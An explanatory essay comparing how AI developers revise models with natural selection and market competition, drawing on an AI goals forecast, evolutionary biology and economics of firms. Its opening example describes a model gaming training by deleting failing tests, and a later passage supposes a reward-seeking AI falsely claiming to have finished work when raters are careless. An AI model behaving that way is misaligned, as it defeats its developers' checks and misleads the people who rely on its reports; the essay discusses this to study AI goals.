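# Natural Selection and Market Selection as Analogies for How AI Developers Revise Their Models

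## What is "not-so-local modification", and where does the comparison come from?

A developer trains an AI model, which changes it in many small steps, and from time to time replaces it with a model that has a different design or course of training. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) called training a "local" modification process and the move between designs a "not-so-local" one. He compared the not-so-local process to natural selection, which shaped human beings, and to the market, in which companies grow or fail. The forecast is about what goals a very capable AI would have, and it is part of AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years.

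Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty software. It gives a model thousands of broken programs and scores each attempt by whether the repaired program passes its tests. After every batch of attempts, the training software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model towards values that would have scored better. These small adjustments are local modifications. After some weeks, most programs pass their tests, but the staff notice that the model often achieves this by deleting the test that failed. More of the same training will not help, because a deleted test scores as well as a passed one. So the company makes a not-so-local modification by discarding the model, putting the tests where the next model cannot change them, and training a new one from scratch, perhaps with a larger network.

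### What training can reach

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its architecture is the fixed arrangement of additions, multiplications and other operations that use those numbers. Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes the architecture as a template with blanks and the parameters as the numbers that fill them. Her simplest example is a straight line, y = ax + b, which might predict ice-cream sales (y) from temperature (x). The parameters are a and b, and each pair of values for them gives a different candidate model. A neural network works the same way but with more parameters. Her toy network has ten, and the largest networks in regular use when she wrote in 2021 had hundreds of billions.

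A training run is one continuous process of adjusting these numbers. The model practises on examples or tasks, and each attempt is scored. When the score rates something the model did, as in the software example, researchers call it a reward. Before the run starts, the developer chooses the architecture, the data, the tasks, the reward and the settings of the learning algorithm, which together make up the training set-up.

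Gradient descent makes the adjustments. For each parameter, the training software computes how much the score would change if that parameter alone went up slightly. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The software then adjusts all the parameters at once by a small amount in the direction that improves the score.

The line with a = 20 and b = 50 predicts 20 × 20 + 50 = 450 ice creams on a 20-degree day, but the shop sells 500. The usual score for a line is the squared error, here 50² = 2,500, and lower is better. The rate of change of that error is −2 × 20 × 50 = −2,000 for a and −2 × 50 = −100 for b. Raising either parameter therefore reduces the error, and raising a reduces it twenty times as fast. With a step size of 0.0001, a goes up by 0.2 and b by 0.01, the prediction rises to about 454, and the squared error falls to about 2,115. A formula gives the best a and b for a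 straight line directly, but a large network has no such formula, so the software takes a very long series of small steps instead.

Cotra classifies gradient descent as a form of local search. A local search starts from one candidate, finds a slight change that scores better, makes it, and repeats. The crudest version tries changes at random, while gradient descent calculates which small change would help most. Because each step is small, the search can miss a much better model elsewhere in the space of possible parameter values if the short steps in that direction all make the score worse. Kokotajlo allows that training might likewise keep making a model more capable while its goals stay the same, because no path of small steps leads to the goals that would score higher.

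Training has another limit, which matters more for the comparison. No values of a and b will turn a straight line into a curve. If sales drop off on the hottest days, somebody has to replace the template, say with y = ax² + bx + c, and fit the new one. Similarly, gradient descent improves whatever score the developer picked but can't switch to a better way of scoring.

The distinction between the two kinds of change is not always sharp. In the scenario, developers by 2027 rarely train a model from scratch. They mostly give an old one much more training, constantly adding new data and tasks. A company that keeps a model's parameters but rewrites its reward has made a change in between, and it is probably better to say which parts changed than to argue over the label.

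### The table

Kokotajlo drew the comparison in Appendix B to the forecast, in a table of three agents: a company with a lofty humanitarian mission, a person who claims to be good and to have altruistic goals, and the scenario's AI. Two of the table's rows concern how each agent changes.

| | Company with a humanitarian mission | Person with altruistic goals | AI in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
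| Not-so-local modification | The market | Evolution by natural selection | The developer iterating on models, architectures and training set-ups |
| Local modification | Responding to incentives over several years as the organisation grows | Learning within a lifetime, as dopamine (a chemical involved in learning from reward) rewires the brain | Training, with its reward function and gradient descent |

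Agent-3, the AI in the last column, is fictional. In the scenario, it is an automated research engineer that does the work of human engineers ten times faster, and the company that made it runs 200,000 copies internally. The company puts about 95% of its research effort and experimental computing power into making its AIs more capable, and only a little into shaping their goals.

Another row of the table covers what each agent's behaviour works towards in practice, whatever the agent professes. Kokotajlo's rough answer for the company and the person is that they often rule out whatever plainly conflicts with their stated principles, then take the option that brings the most profit or status, so a mission can gradually give way. He has no such answer for the AI and calls it "the quadrillion-dollar question". The reason for the comparison is that people have observed companies and human beings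 for a long time, and the hope is that some of what they know will also apply to AI.

The table names the parallel without arguing that it holds, and the cases in its top row differ noticeably. Natural selection changes populations rather than individual people, who are born with the result. The market does act on individual companies, but it also supplies many of the incentives in the row below, so much the same force appears twice in the company's column. An AI developer can look at what went wrong and deliberately redesign the next model. Some writers would move evolution down a row and compare it with training.

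### Six places an AI's goals might come from

Kokotajlo uses "goal" to cover principles such as honesty as well as outcomes that an agent works to bring about. He lists six possible sources of Agent-3's goals.

1. The written specification, or Spec: the AI follows the developer's document on how it should behave, even where its authors meant something else or where a breach would earn more reward.
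2. The developers' intentions: the AI does what its makers meant, even where the Spec conflicts with it.
3. An unintended version of the Spec or the intentions: some of the principles stick and others do not, or they stick with a changed meaning.
4. Reward: the AI works towards a high score, or towards whatever would have scored highly if training were still going on.
5. Proxies: the AI works towards something that went along with reward during training, which includes things useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge, resources and power.
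6. Other goals: the AI takes over a role from science fiction in its training text, for instance, or reasons its way to a morality of its own.

An AI that follows the Spec, one that seeks reward, and one that follows a distorted version of the Spec would behave alike much of the time. Say the Spec contains the sentence "Always be honest", and the AI has to report on a task it only half finished. If the raters are careful, the AI that follows the Spec and the one that seeks reward will both admit that they didn't finish. When the raters are careless, the reward-seeker will claim to have finished, and the AI with the distorted Spec might write something true but misleading and count that as honest.

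The reward alone may not determine which goal a network learns. In an experiment Kokotajlo describes, researchers trained a small network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top-right area. When they later put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese and on to the top-right corner. "Get the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner, then get the cheese" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not have favored one over the other. Kokotajlo attributes the outcome to the network's inductive biases, meaning that some ideas are easier for a given architecture to learn than others. Developers change architectures between models, so a redesign could alter which goal a network learns even if the reward stays the same.

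The sharpest disagreement is over whether training will produce an AI that aims at reward. The argument that it will is that an AI with any other goal will sometimes score lower than one that aims at the score, and training will correct the difference whenever it appears. Kokotajlo gives several replies. A training run has a finite number of steps, and real conflicts between reward and the AI's other goals may be too rare to matter. Humans also learn from reward, and few of them care mainly about their own reinforcement (drug addicts may come closest). A competent safety team could also give the AI a task that rewards an obvious breach of the Spec and see whether it commits one. This last reply depends on people examining the model from outside and acting on what they find, so it involves not-so-local modification at least as much as training.

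Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely every candidate was to feature prominently in Agent-3's real goals. Several can be true together, so the figures need not add up to 100%. For reward they gave 50%, 5% and 20% respectively, for proxies 50%, 80% and 50%, and for other goals 50%, 90% and 50%. They call these figures guesses, and the spread is probably more informative than any single number. They agreed most on a mixture, in which the AI pursues different goals in different circumstances, and all three put that at 80% or higher. The Spec could well persist as the AI's goal in clear-cut cases, with something else in the rest.

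### What natural selection requires

The comparison with natural selection is at least open to checking, because biologists have said what the process needs. The version that many later writers follow comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. He gave three conditions:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
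- Differential fitness: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
- Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

Darwin used wolves as one example of natural selection. Some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged ones catch more prey and raise more young, and the young take after their parents, so the trait spreads.

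None of this requires genes. Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work just as well, as long as offspring are correlated with their parents. The reason one variant outdoes another doesn't matter either. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also cites experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues let bare RNA molecules copy themselves in a solution with an enzyme. With an inhibitor added, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the mutant multiplies about a thousandfold in twenty minutes and the original about thirtyfold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. If selection can act on molecules in a solution, it might also act on companies and AI models, and a developer's deliberate choice between models would not rule that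 out.

The conditions are a good checklist but not an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives counterexamples. A population can change even though its variants leave equal numbers of offspring, if one variant breeds twice as fast. A population can also meet every condition without changing, if selection keeps several variants in balance. According to the entry, Lewontin reworded the third condition in 1978 to require that offspring resemble their parents in their traits, rather than specifically in their fitness. The later wording is more useful for AI, where we want to know whether a new model resembles the old one in its goals.

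The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Samir Okasha, explains that a trait can be associated with higher fitness and be heritable, both on average, and still not spread. For example, AI models with a certain goal might have more successors than other models, and their successors might tend to share the goal. Yet the goal could fail to spread if the models with many successors are the ones whose successors lack it, while the models that pass it on have few. Okasha proposes checking directly whether the parents with the most offspring are also the ones whose offspring have the trait.

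Heredity is hard to apply to companies, because a successful firm often just grows and leaves no offspring. For AI models, the questions are how many distinct candidates a developer has to choose from, why it continues one line and drops another, and how much a new model takes from the last. A conclusion about the models' goals also requires that the goals themselves differ from model to model, affect which models get successors, and pass from one model to the next.

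## How does natural selection change what animals want?

Lewontin's conditions settle whether a trait can evolve, but not how fast. For speed, people who breed animals and plants use a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is a trait's average among the individuals that become parents minus its average in the whole population. The response, R, is how far the population's average moves in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. It runs from 0 to 1.

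Suppose we measure curiosity in mice by how long each one explores an open space. The average is 100 seconds, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20. If the mice that breed average 110 seconds, the selection differential S is 10 seconds, or 0.5 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation averages 104 seconds, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations.

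This selection is gentle, with about the same differential as letting the most curious 70% breed, if the trait follows a bell curve. If heritability and the pressure stayed the same, ten such generations would bring the average to 140 seconds, a level that only about 2% of the original mice reached. They may not stay the same, because selection tends to reduce the variation it acts on. If the mice differ only because some had an easier start in life, h² is zero, and breeding from the most curious won't make the next generation more curious.

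The breeder's equation assumes that offspring take after their parents in a regular way. George Price derived an equation that does without this assumption:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its number of offspring, and both a bar and E mark an average over the population. For each parent, Δz is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. The part with the covariance, Cov(w,z), is the selection term, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The rest is the transmission term, which averages Δz, counting each parent once for every offspring.

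Four animals that reproduce without mating are enough to try it on.

| Parent explores for | Number of offspring | Each offspring explores for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | – |
| 2 minutes | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 2.5 minutes |

The parents average 2.5 minutes. The more curious ones leave more offspring, which gives a selection term of +0.75. But the most successful parent has two of the four offspring, and each falls 1.5 minutes short of it, so the transmission term is 2 × (−1.5) / 4 = −0.75. The two terms cancel, and the new average is still 2.5 minutes. Okasha warned of this failure, in which parents with more of a trait leave more offspring, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but the trait still doesn't spread.

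The breeder's equation is a special case of Price's equation. Its S is the selection term, and when offspring fall part of the way back towards the population's average, the transmission term is −(1 − h²)S. For the mice, selection contributes +10 seconds and transmission −6, so the overall change is +4 seconds. Price's equation applies to anything that leaves successors, including AI models.

### Mutation and chance

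Natural selection can only act on differences between animals. Mutations, which are copying errors in the genes, keep adding new differences. They arise regardless of what the animal needs. Many are harmful, and most of the rest have little effect.

The covariance in Price's equation can also come from luck. A flood may drown the most curious mice for reasons unrelated to their curiosity. Biologists call this kind of change drift, and in small populations it can easily outweigh selection.

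Suppose 20 animals reproduce without mating, and half of them carry a gene variant that makes them more curious and gives them 1% more offspring on average. Selection should raise the variant's share from 50% to about 50.25% in one generation, but with so few animals, chance typically moves the share up or down by about 11 percentage points. Eventually one of the two variants takes over, and by the standard approximation it is the better one only 55% of the time. Among 1,000 animals, the variant with the same 1% advantage takes over almost every time. As a rough rule, chance dominates when the advantage is well below one divided by the size of the population.

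A new mutation is especially easy to lose because it starts in a single animal. Even in a very large population, a mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading. So a slightly helpful drive may never become established. In a small population, a slightly harmful drive may also spread by chance.

### Innate drives and learned goals

Genes specify very little of what an animal ends up wanting. A rat starts with hunger, a liking for some tastes, and a brain that can learn which actions lead to food. After a few nights in the alley behind a restaurant, it has learned to want the bins there. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, a paper on simulated evolution, describes a similar process in which genes specify coarse attributes of a nervous system, and experience then refines them in an environment that holds more information than genes could represent.

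Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the division in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. Primary rewards are those that evolution built in because they mattered for reproduction. The animal learns what predicts them, and those predictors become rewarding too, so the smell of the alley can attract the rat before it has eaten anything.

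Psychologists have disagreed about how many of an animal's motives are innate. In an influential theory, Clark Hull proposed that animals start with a few needs, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and acquire all other motives by association with these. Exploration did not fit this theory. In 1950 Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any outside reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will even cross an electrified grid to get there. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that it leads to food. Learned rewards also stop motivating animals unless they keep leading to primary ones, whereas the chance to explore continues to motivate them. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity is a product of evolution, and the evidence they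 review makes this the more likely explanation.

Evolution didn't give animals a single drive to have as many descendants as possible. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that such a drive would be best for an agent that fully understood how the world works. An agent without that understanding leaves more descendants if it values intermediate things like eating and sex for themselves, which may be why people pursue both with little thought for their genes.

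Computer experiments can simulate evolution and learning together. An outer search selects among learners, as evolution does, while each learner changes its behaviour within its own lifetime.

### Learning as a guide to evolution

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with a neural network of 20 possible connections. An organism gains a reproductive advantage only if all 20 are right. Getting 19 right gives no advantage, so evolution by itself can only try the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible networks at random.

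Each connection has its own gene, which can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent), or ? (the organism has a switch to set it). In each learning trial, the organism sets all its switches at random. If this produces the right network, it keeps the settings, and otherwise it tries again. What it learns does not change its genes.

An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, so it has about a 62% chance of finding the right network in 1,000 trials. With fifteen correct genes and five switches, the chance is 1 in 32 per trial, and it will succeed very quickly. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. Organisms with more correct genes therefore do better on average, so selection can favor additional correct genes long before any organism has the full set. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) says that learning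 gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896.

The simulated population reached the target with learning, after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, but never reached it without learning. Mating explains part of the difference. An organism born with the right network will nearly always mate with one that lacks it, and their offspring will have a wrong gene somewhere. On average, a good genotype then leaves fewer than one good descendant, so it dies out even if it arises repeatedly. When offspring can fill some gaps by learning, the average rises above one.

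The population did not go on to fix every connection in its genes. An organism with only a few connections left to learn finds the right settings within a few trials, so there was very little selection for fixing those too. Genes don't have to specify what an organism can learn quickly and reliably.

*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that setting switches at random is not really learning. Hinton and Nowlan had anticipated this and argued that a better learning method would only strengthen the effect. But they acknowledged that their target was extreme and unrealistic. They left it to biologists to determine whether real evolutionary problems already have gentle slopes, in which case the Baldwin effect matters little.

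The model also assumes that an organism can recognise the right network when it finds it. Without some innate standard of success, the organism would have no reason to stop changing the switches. The simulation builds in this standard, so it does not have to evolve.

### Letting the standard of success evolve

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) removed that assumption. Its agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in and walls they can bump into. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network, which learning changes, turns what the agent senses into a movement. The evaluation network turns the same information into a single number rating how good the situation is, and it stays fixed for the agent's life.

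The learning algorithm makes a move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation network's output rises afterward, and less likely if it falls. Nobody tells the agents that plants are good or carnivores bad. Agents whose evaluation network happens to rate plants highly learn to approach them, eat more, and leave more offspring, which inherit the network with small mutations. The evaluation network is a set of inherited goals, and natural selection is the only outside check on them.

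Ackley and Littman found that populations survived better with both learning and evolution than with either alone. A population survives until its last agent dies. They published no statistical tests and few of their settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

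| Population | Average survival in steps | Runs still alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Combining learning and evolution again worked better than learning alone, by a small but statistically clear margin. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random, though this probably understates what evolution can do, since 2,000 steps give it little time. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents that used a short list of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. With learning alone, these agents survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural agents with both learning and evolution. In this experiment, a better-designed learner helped more than adding evolution to a weaker one.

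The original experiment also followed one successful population for millions of steps, until it died out. Early on, the agents had to learn to approach plants. Their descendants increasingly did so from birth, which is the Baldwin effect again. Later came a less expected effect, which Ackley and Littman called shielding. Once the inherited actions were good enough, an agent could survive with a poor evaluation network, and selection stopped removing poor ones. An agent could approach plants all its life even though its inherited evaluation network rated them badly. Selection maintains an innate goal only while the goal affects survival or reproduction, and after that mutation and drift can alter it.

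An ill-suited innate reward can also make learning work against evolution. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate. When the reward depended only on energy, the agents lost interest in mating as they learned. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem.

### The reward that serves fitness best

Griffioen and colleagues added their extra reward by hand. Singh and colleagues instead searched for whichever reward would lead to the highest fitness. Their outer search picks a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each situation. An agent then spends a lifetime in a randomly chosen world, learning to collect as much of that reward as it can. Afterwards, the search counts the agent's fitness, which is a separate quantity, and looks for the reward function with the highest average:

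r* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime under a given reward function, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E averages over worlds and luck. The "arg max" selects the reward function with the highest average fitness. One candidate always rewards exactly what counts as fitness, so by definition the best reward function cannot do worse than that one. The experiments could show how much better it does and what it rewards.

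In one experiment, the world is a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and then the food escapes. An open box has a one in ten chance of closing at each step. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version of the experiment, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life.

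The best reward function for that version gives 0.3 or 0.5 when the agent has just eaten and −0.05 in most hungry states, but only −0.01 when a box is half open. This makes opening a box slightly attractive in itself. During the first half of their lives the agents "play" with the boxes, so when food appears they already know where to go and what to do. They also learn to run back and forth between the two boxes, which brings in more food in most of the worlds. Agents with the best reward based purely on fitness mostly wait beside one box for it to close. Some reward functions caused too much play, leading agents to open boxes even more often without taking the time to eat.

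The gap was much wider in an experiment with a simulated bird. The bird moves around three short dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. It can't see the worm until it is on the same square, and once it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans its moves with a model of the world that it builds from experience, but the model doesn't account for where the bird has just looked.

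The bird is rewarded for eating and for novelty. Novelty is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action in the same state after one step earns 0, and after ten steps 0.9. Over a life of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, because they got stuck in places where their model wrongly predicted food. Birds that moved at random ate 61. Birds with the best mixture of rewards, which gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, ate 409 on average.

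So an agent whose only goal was the thing selected for did far worse by that standard than an agent that mostly wanted novelty. This happened because the agent had limited time and ability to learn. Singh and colleagues point out that in an unchanging world, a simple reward for fitness would eventually lead to the best behaviour if the agent lived long enough and its learning method was certain to find that behaviour. But real lives are short, so how quickly an animal learns can matter more than what it would eventually learn. A drive such as curiosity can partly make up for these limits.

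The outer search in these experiments tried reward functions made from a few features that the researchers had picked. It did not simulate evolution, as it had no mutation, inheritance or drift. The researchers also set the chance of a box closing so that running between the boxes would be advantageous. The experiments therefore don't show how easily natural selection finds rewards this useful.

### What selection fixes and what it leaves open

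In the box experiment, agents with the same reward function and learning rule can learn to go to different places, one to the two northern corners and another to the two eastern ones. Singh and colleagues generalize that the outer search captures what stays the same across lifetimes, such as food being in boxes, while learning captures what is constant within a single lifetime, such as where the boxes are. So in animals, natural selection mainly fixes the drives, the learning rules and the rough layout of the brain, and leaves most particular goals to experience.

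Learned goals can therefore change a great deal while the genes stay the same. If the restaurant closes, the rat will want different bins within days, whereas the mice's curiosity shifted by a fifth of a standard deviation in a generation. Selection can influence learned goals only indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding or how it learns, so the same change in a drive may produce different goals in different surroundings.

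Selection can also change how much of a behaviour is innate and how much is learned. If the surroundings stay the same for many generations and learning is slow or dangerous, selection favours animals that need less of it, as happened when Ackley and Littman's agents began to approach plants from birth. Where learning is quick and easy, as with the last few switches in Hinton and Nowlan's model, animals can go on relying on it indefinitely.

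## How strongly does market competition select among firms?

Market selection can change an industry even if no firm changes. Suppose half the bakeries in a town have efficient ovens. If those bakeries expand and some of the others close, the average oven in the town becomes more efficient, even though no baker has replaced one. But bakers can also buy new ovens, copy each other, or change their goals. Kokotajlo's table lists the market and a company's own response to incentives in separate rows, so we need to know how much of the change in an industry comes from each.

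### What survival implies about profit

Economics textbooks usually assume that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that maximising profit can't guide a firm's choices when the future is uncertain, because each plan has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. A baker might choose between a second shop, which would earn more on average but could bankrupt her, and a delivery van, which would earn a little less on average with hardly any risk. She can prefer one option, but she can't know in advance which will earn more.

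Alchian proposed looking at firms' results instead of their owners' intentions. Firms that make a profit survive, and firms that make losses disappear. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, so even the survivors may fall far short of the best possible performance.

His most extreme example involves no foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still driving, and anyone who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this. Similarly, an economist can predict that higher wages will lead an industry to use fewer workers per machine, even if every manager truthfully reports not changing the workforce. The firms that already used fewer workers have lower costs, so more of them survive.

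Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. So a firm's survival for a hundred years is poor evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started out and what risks they took.

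Alchian distinguishes this process, in which the environment "adopts" some firms, from adaptation, in which firms change themselves. Firms adapt mainly by copying successful firms and by trial and error. Copying is the counterpart of heredity, and a firm that copies badly sometimes finds something better by accident. Trial and error is a local search, and Alchian compares a firm that relies on it to a nearsighted grasshopper that can get stuck on top of one rock in a mound. If conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its latest change helped.

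Milton Friedman's 1953 version of the argument is stronger than Alchian's because it requires surviving firms to behave much as a maximiser would, not just to make a profit. In the central passage, which Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Friedman argued that whatever determines a firm's behaviour, the firm will prosper and expand when it happens to act as a rational, well-informed maximiser would, and will lose resources when it doesn't. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised their returns. Blume and Easley group Alchian with Friedman. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists value Alchian's article as a defence of maximisation, but evolutionary economists also claim it.

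Winter examined Friedman's claim in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), partly with simple models of an industry. He later reported in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions. Hodgson, in *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), describes Winter's critique as an attempt to identify when selection could favour maximisers.

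Market selection needs a form of heredity, meaning that firms have to keep the policies that made them profitable. Friedman allowed a firm's behaviour to come from habit, chance or anything else. If it comes from chance, a firm that finds the best policy this year may drop it next year, and its profits will then fund the growth of a firm that no longer uses it. Some firm also has to try the best policy, and profitable firms have to use their profits to grow.

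Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, treated routines as what firms inherit. A routine is a repeated pattern of behaviour, such as the way a supermarket sets its prices or restocks its shelves. It can outlast the staff who follow it, and a growing firm can carry it into new branches. Winter points to studies of large businesses that set prices, output and purchases through standard procedures and local problem-solving, without calculating the most profitable choice. He also distinguishes the written procedure from what people actually do, which may be quite different. An animal cannot change the genes it passes on, but a firm can replace a routine that works poorly and pass on the new one.

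Winter and Nelson did not expect selection to produce maximisers reliably. Blume and Easley quote their observation that the most profitable decision rule may change with market conditions. For example, factories that always run at full capacity may do best while prices are high. As these factories expand, prices fall, and a more cautious rule may then earn more.

Blume and Easley worked out conditions under which Friedman's conclusion holds. In their basic model, a firm can grow only by reinvesting its earnings. If the owners of two firms are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit eventually drives out one that persistently earns a lower return. But the less profitable firm can win if its owner is more patient and takes out less money. Suppose one firm earns 8% a year, and its owner then takes out 5% of the total. It grows by a factor of 1.08 × 0.95 = 1.026, or 2.6% a year. A firm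 that earns 5%, with an owner who takes out 2%, grows by 2.9% a year and slowly overtakes it.

Even when only profit-maximising firms survive, the industry may not settle down, because prices change as firms grow and can keep cycling. Firms that do not maximise profit may also survive if outside investors disagree about which firms are profitable, because some investors will fund them. Blume and Easley give examples in which these mistaken investors grow wealthier, so they can support such firms indefinitely. Alchian's weaker claim is therefore safer when the special conditions do not hold.

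### How fast market shares change

The replicator model gives a rough idea of the speed. It treats a firm's share of an industry as a biologist would treat a variant's share of a population:

s′ = s × (1 + g) / (1 + ḡ)

Here s is a firm's share of the industry's capital this year and s′ is its share next year. The firm grows at rate g, and ḡ is the industry's average growth rate, weighted by firm size. A firm gains share whenever it grows faster than this average.

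If two firms of equal size reinvest all their profits, one at a return of 8% a year and the other at 5%, their combined size grows by 6.5% in the first year. The more profitable firm's share rises from 50% to 50% × 1.08 / 1.065, or about 50.7%. The ratio of its size to the other firm's grows by a factor of 1.08 / 1.05, or about 1.029, each year. It reaches a 90% share, a ratio of nine to one, after ln 9 / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 78 years.

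| Years | Share of the more profitable firm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 25 | 67% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 78 | 90% |

A newcomer with the same advantage and a 1% share would need about 163 years to reach half the market. Few industries stay the same for that long, so if reinvested profit were the only mechanism, conditions would usually change before selection had shifted market shares much.

Outside capital can speed this up a lot. If investors match every pound of profit that the better firm reinvests, it grows by 16% a year and reaches a 90% share in about 22 years. The process can be faster still if the better firm's expansion lowers prices until the weaker firm makes losses. If the weaker firm then shrinks by 5% a year instead of growing by 5%, the better firm needs only about 17 years, even without outside capital, and in practice the weaker firm's bank may close it well before then.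 A takeover can finish the process in a day, although the acquired firm's staff may keep their old routines.

When weaker firms imitate the practice that makes a stronger firm profitable, the practice spreads through the industry while market shares stay where they are. Imitation also removes the difference in returns, so selection on that practice stops. An industry can therefore change quickly even when selection between its firms is weak.

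### Reallocation and change within firms

Economists have tried to measure the two routes by looking at productivity, which is output per unit of input. Suppose two factories have equal shares of an industry, with productivities of 10 and 6, so the average is 8. Some years later, the better factory has reached 11 and has 60% of the industry, while the other is still at 6 and has 40%. The average has risen to 9. This gain of 1 has three parts:

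- Change within factories, at their original shares, adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- The shift between factories, at their original productivities, adds 0.1 × (10 − 8) − 0.1 × (6 − 8) = 0.4.
- The factory that improved also grew, which adds a cross term of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The shift between factories is the selection term of Price's equation, and the other two parts together are its transmission term. Factories in a real industry also open and close, and economists count that effect separately.

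Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, found that about half of the productivity growth of American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987 came from change within plants, a third from the cross term, and a quarter from new plants replacing those that closed. The shift towards plants that had been more productive at the start made a slightly negative contribution. So selection among continuing plants was weak, and most selection came from entry and exit. The contribution from entry and exit may itself overstate selection among firms, because a company that closes an old factory and builds a new one is counted as an exit and an entry.

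The balance differs between industries. In a later study of American shops in the 1990s, the same economists found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from new shops replacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains. This fits Winter and Nelson's picture well, since a chain spreads its routines by opening branches.

Dosi and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, compared manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They also found that change within firms contributed more to productivity growth than reallocation between them. A firm's productivity relative to its competitors explained little of its growth, while recent improvements in its productivity explained somewhat more. The replicator model assumes a steady link between a firm's advantage and its growth, so it is probably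 too simple for these industries.

Productivity may also be the wrong trait to look at. Most data record sales in money, so a plant that charges high prices looks more productive than it is. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying products such as concrete and bread, for which they had physical quantities as well as prices. They found that the market selected plants for profitability rather than physical efficiency. Efficient plants tended to do better, but differences in demand mattered more for survival. A wasteful concrete plant can stay open if local builders have no other supplier.

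### Inertia

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman expected populations of organisations to change mainly through selection, because they thought individual organisations were bad at changing. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they listed several reasons, including money already sunk in equipment, internal politics and legal barriers to entering new fields. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that selection itself produces this resistance to change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organisations achieve this by doing things the same way every day, which makes them harder to change.

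Hannan and Freeman's argument applied most strongly to four core features of an organisation: stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. They thought that changing one of these exposes an established organisation to some of the risks a new one faces, so it is more likely to fail for a while. If they are right, stated goals across an industry should change mainly because new organisations replace old ones.

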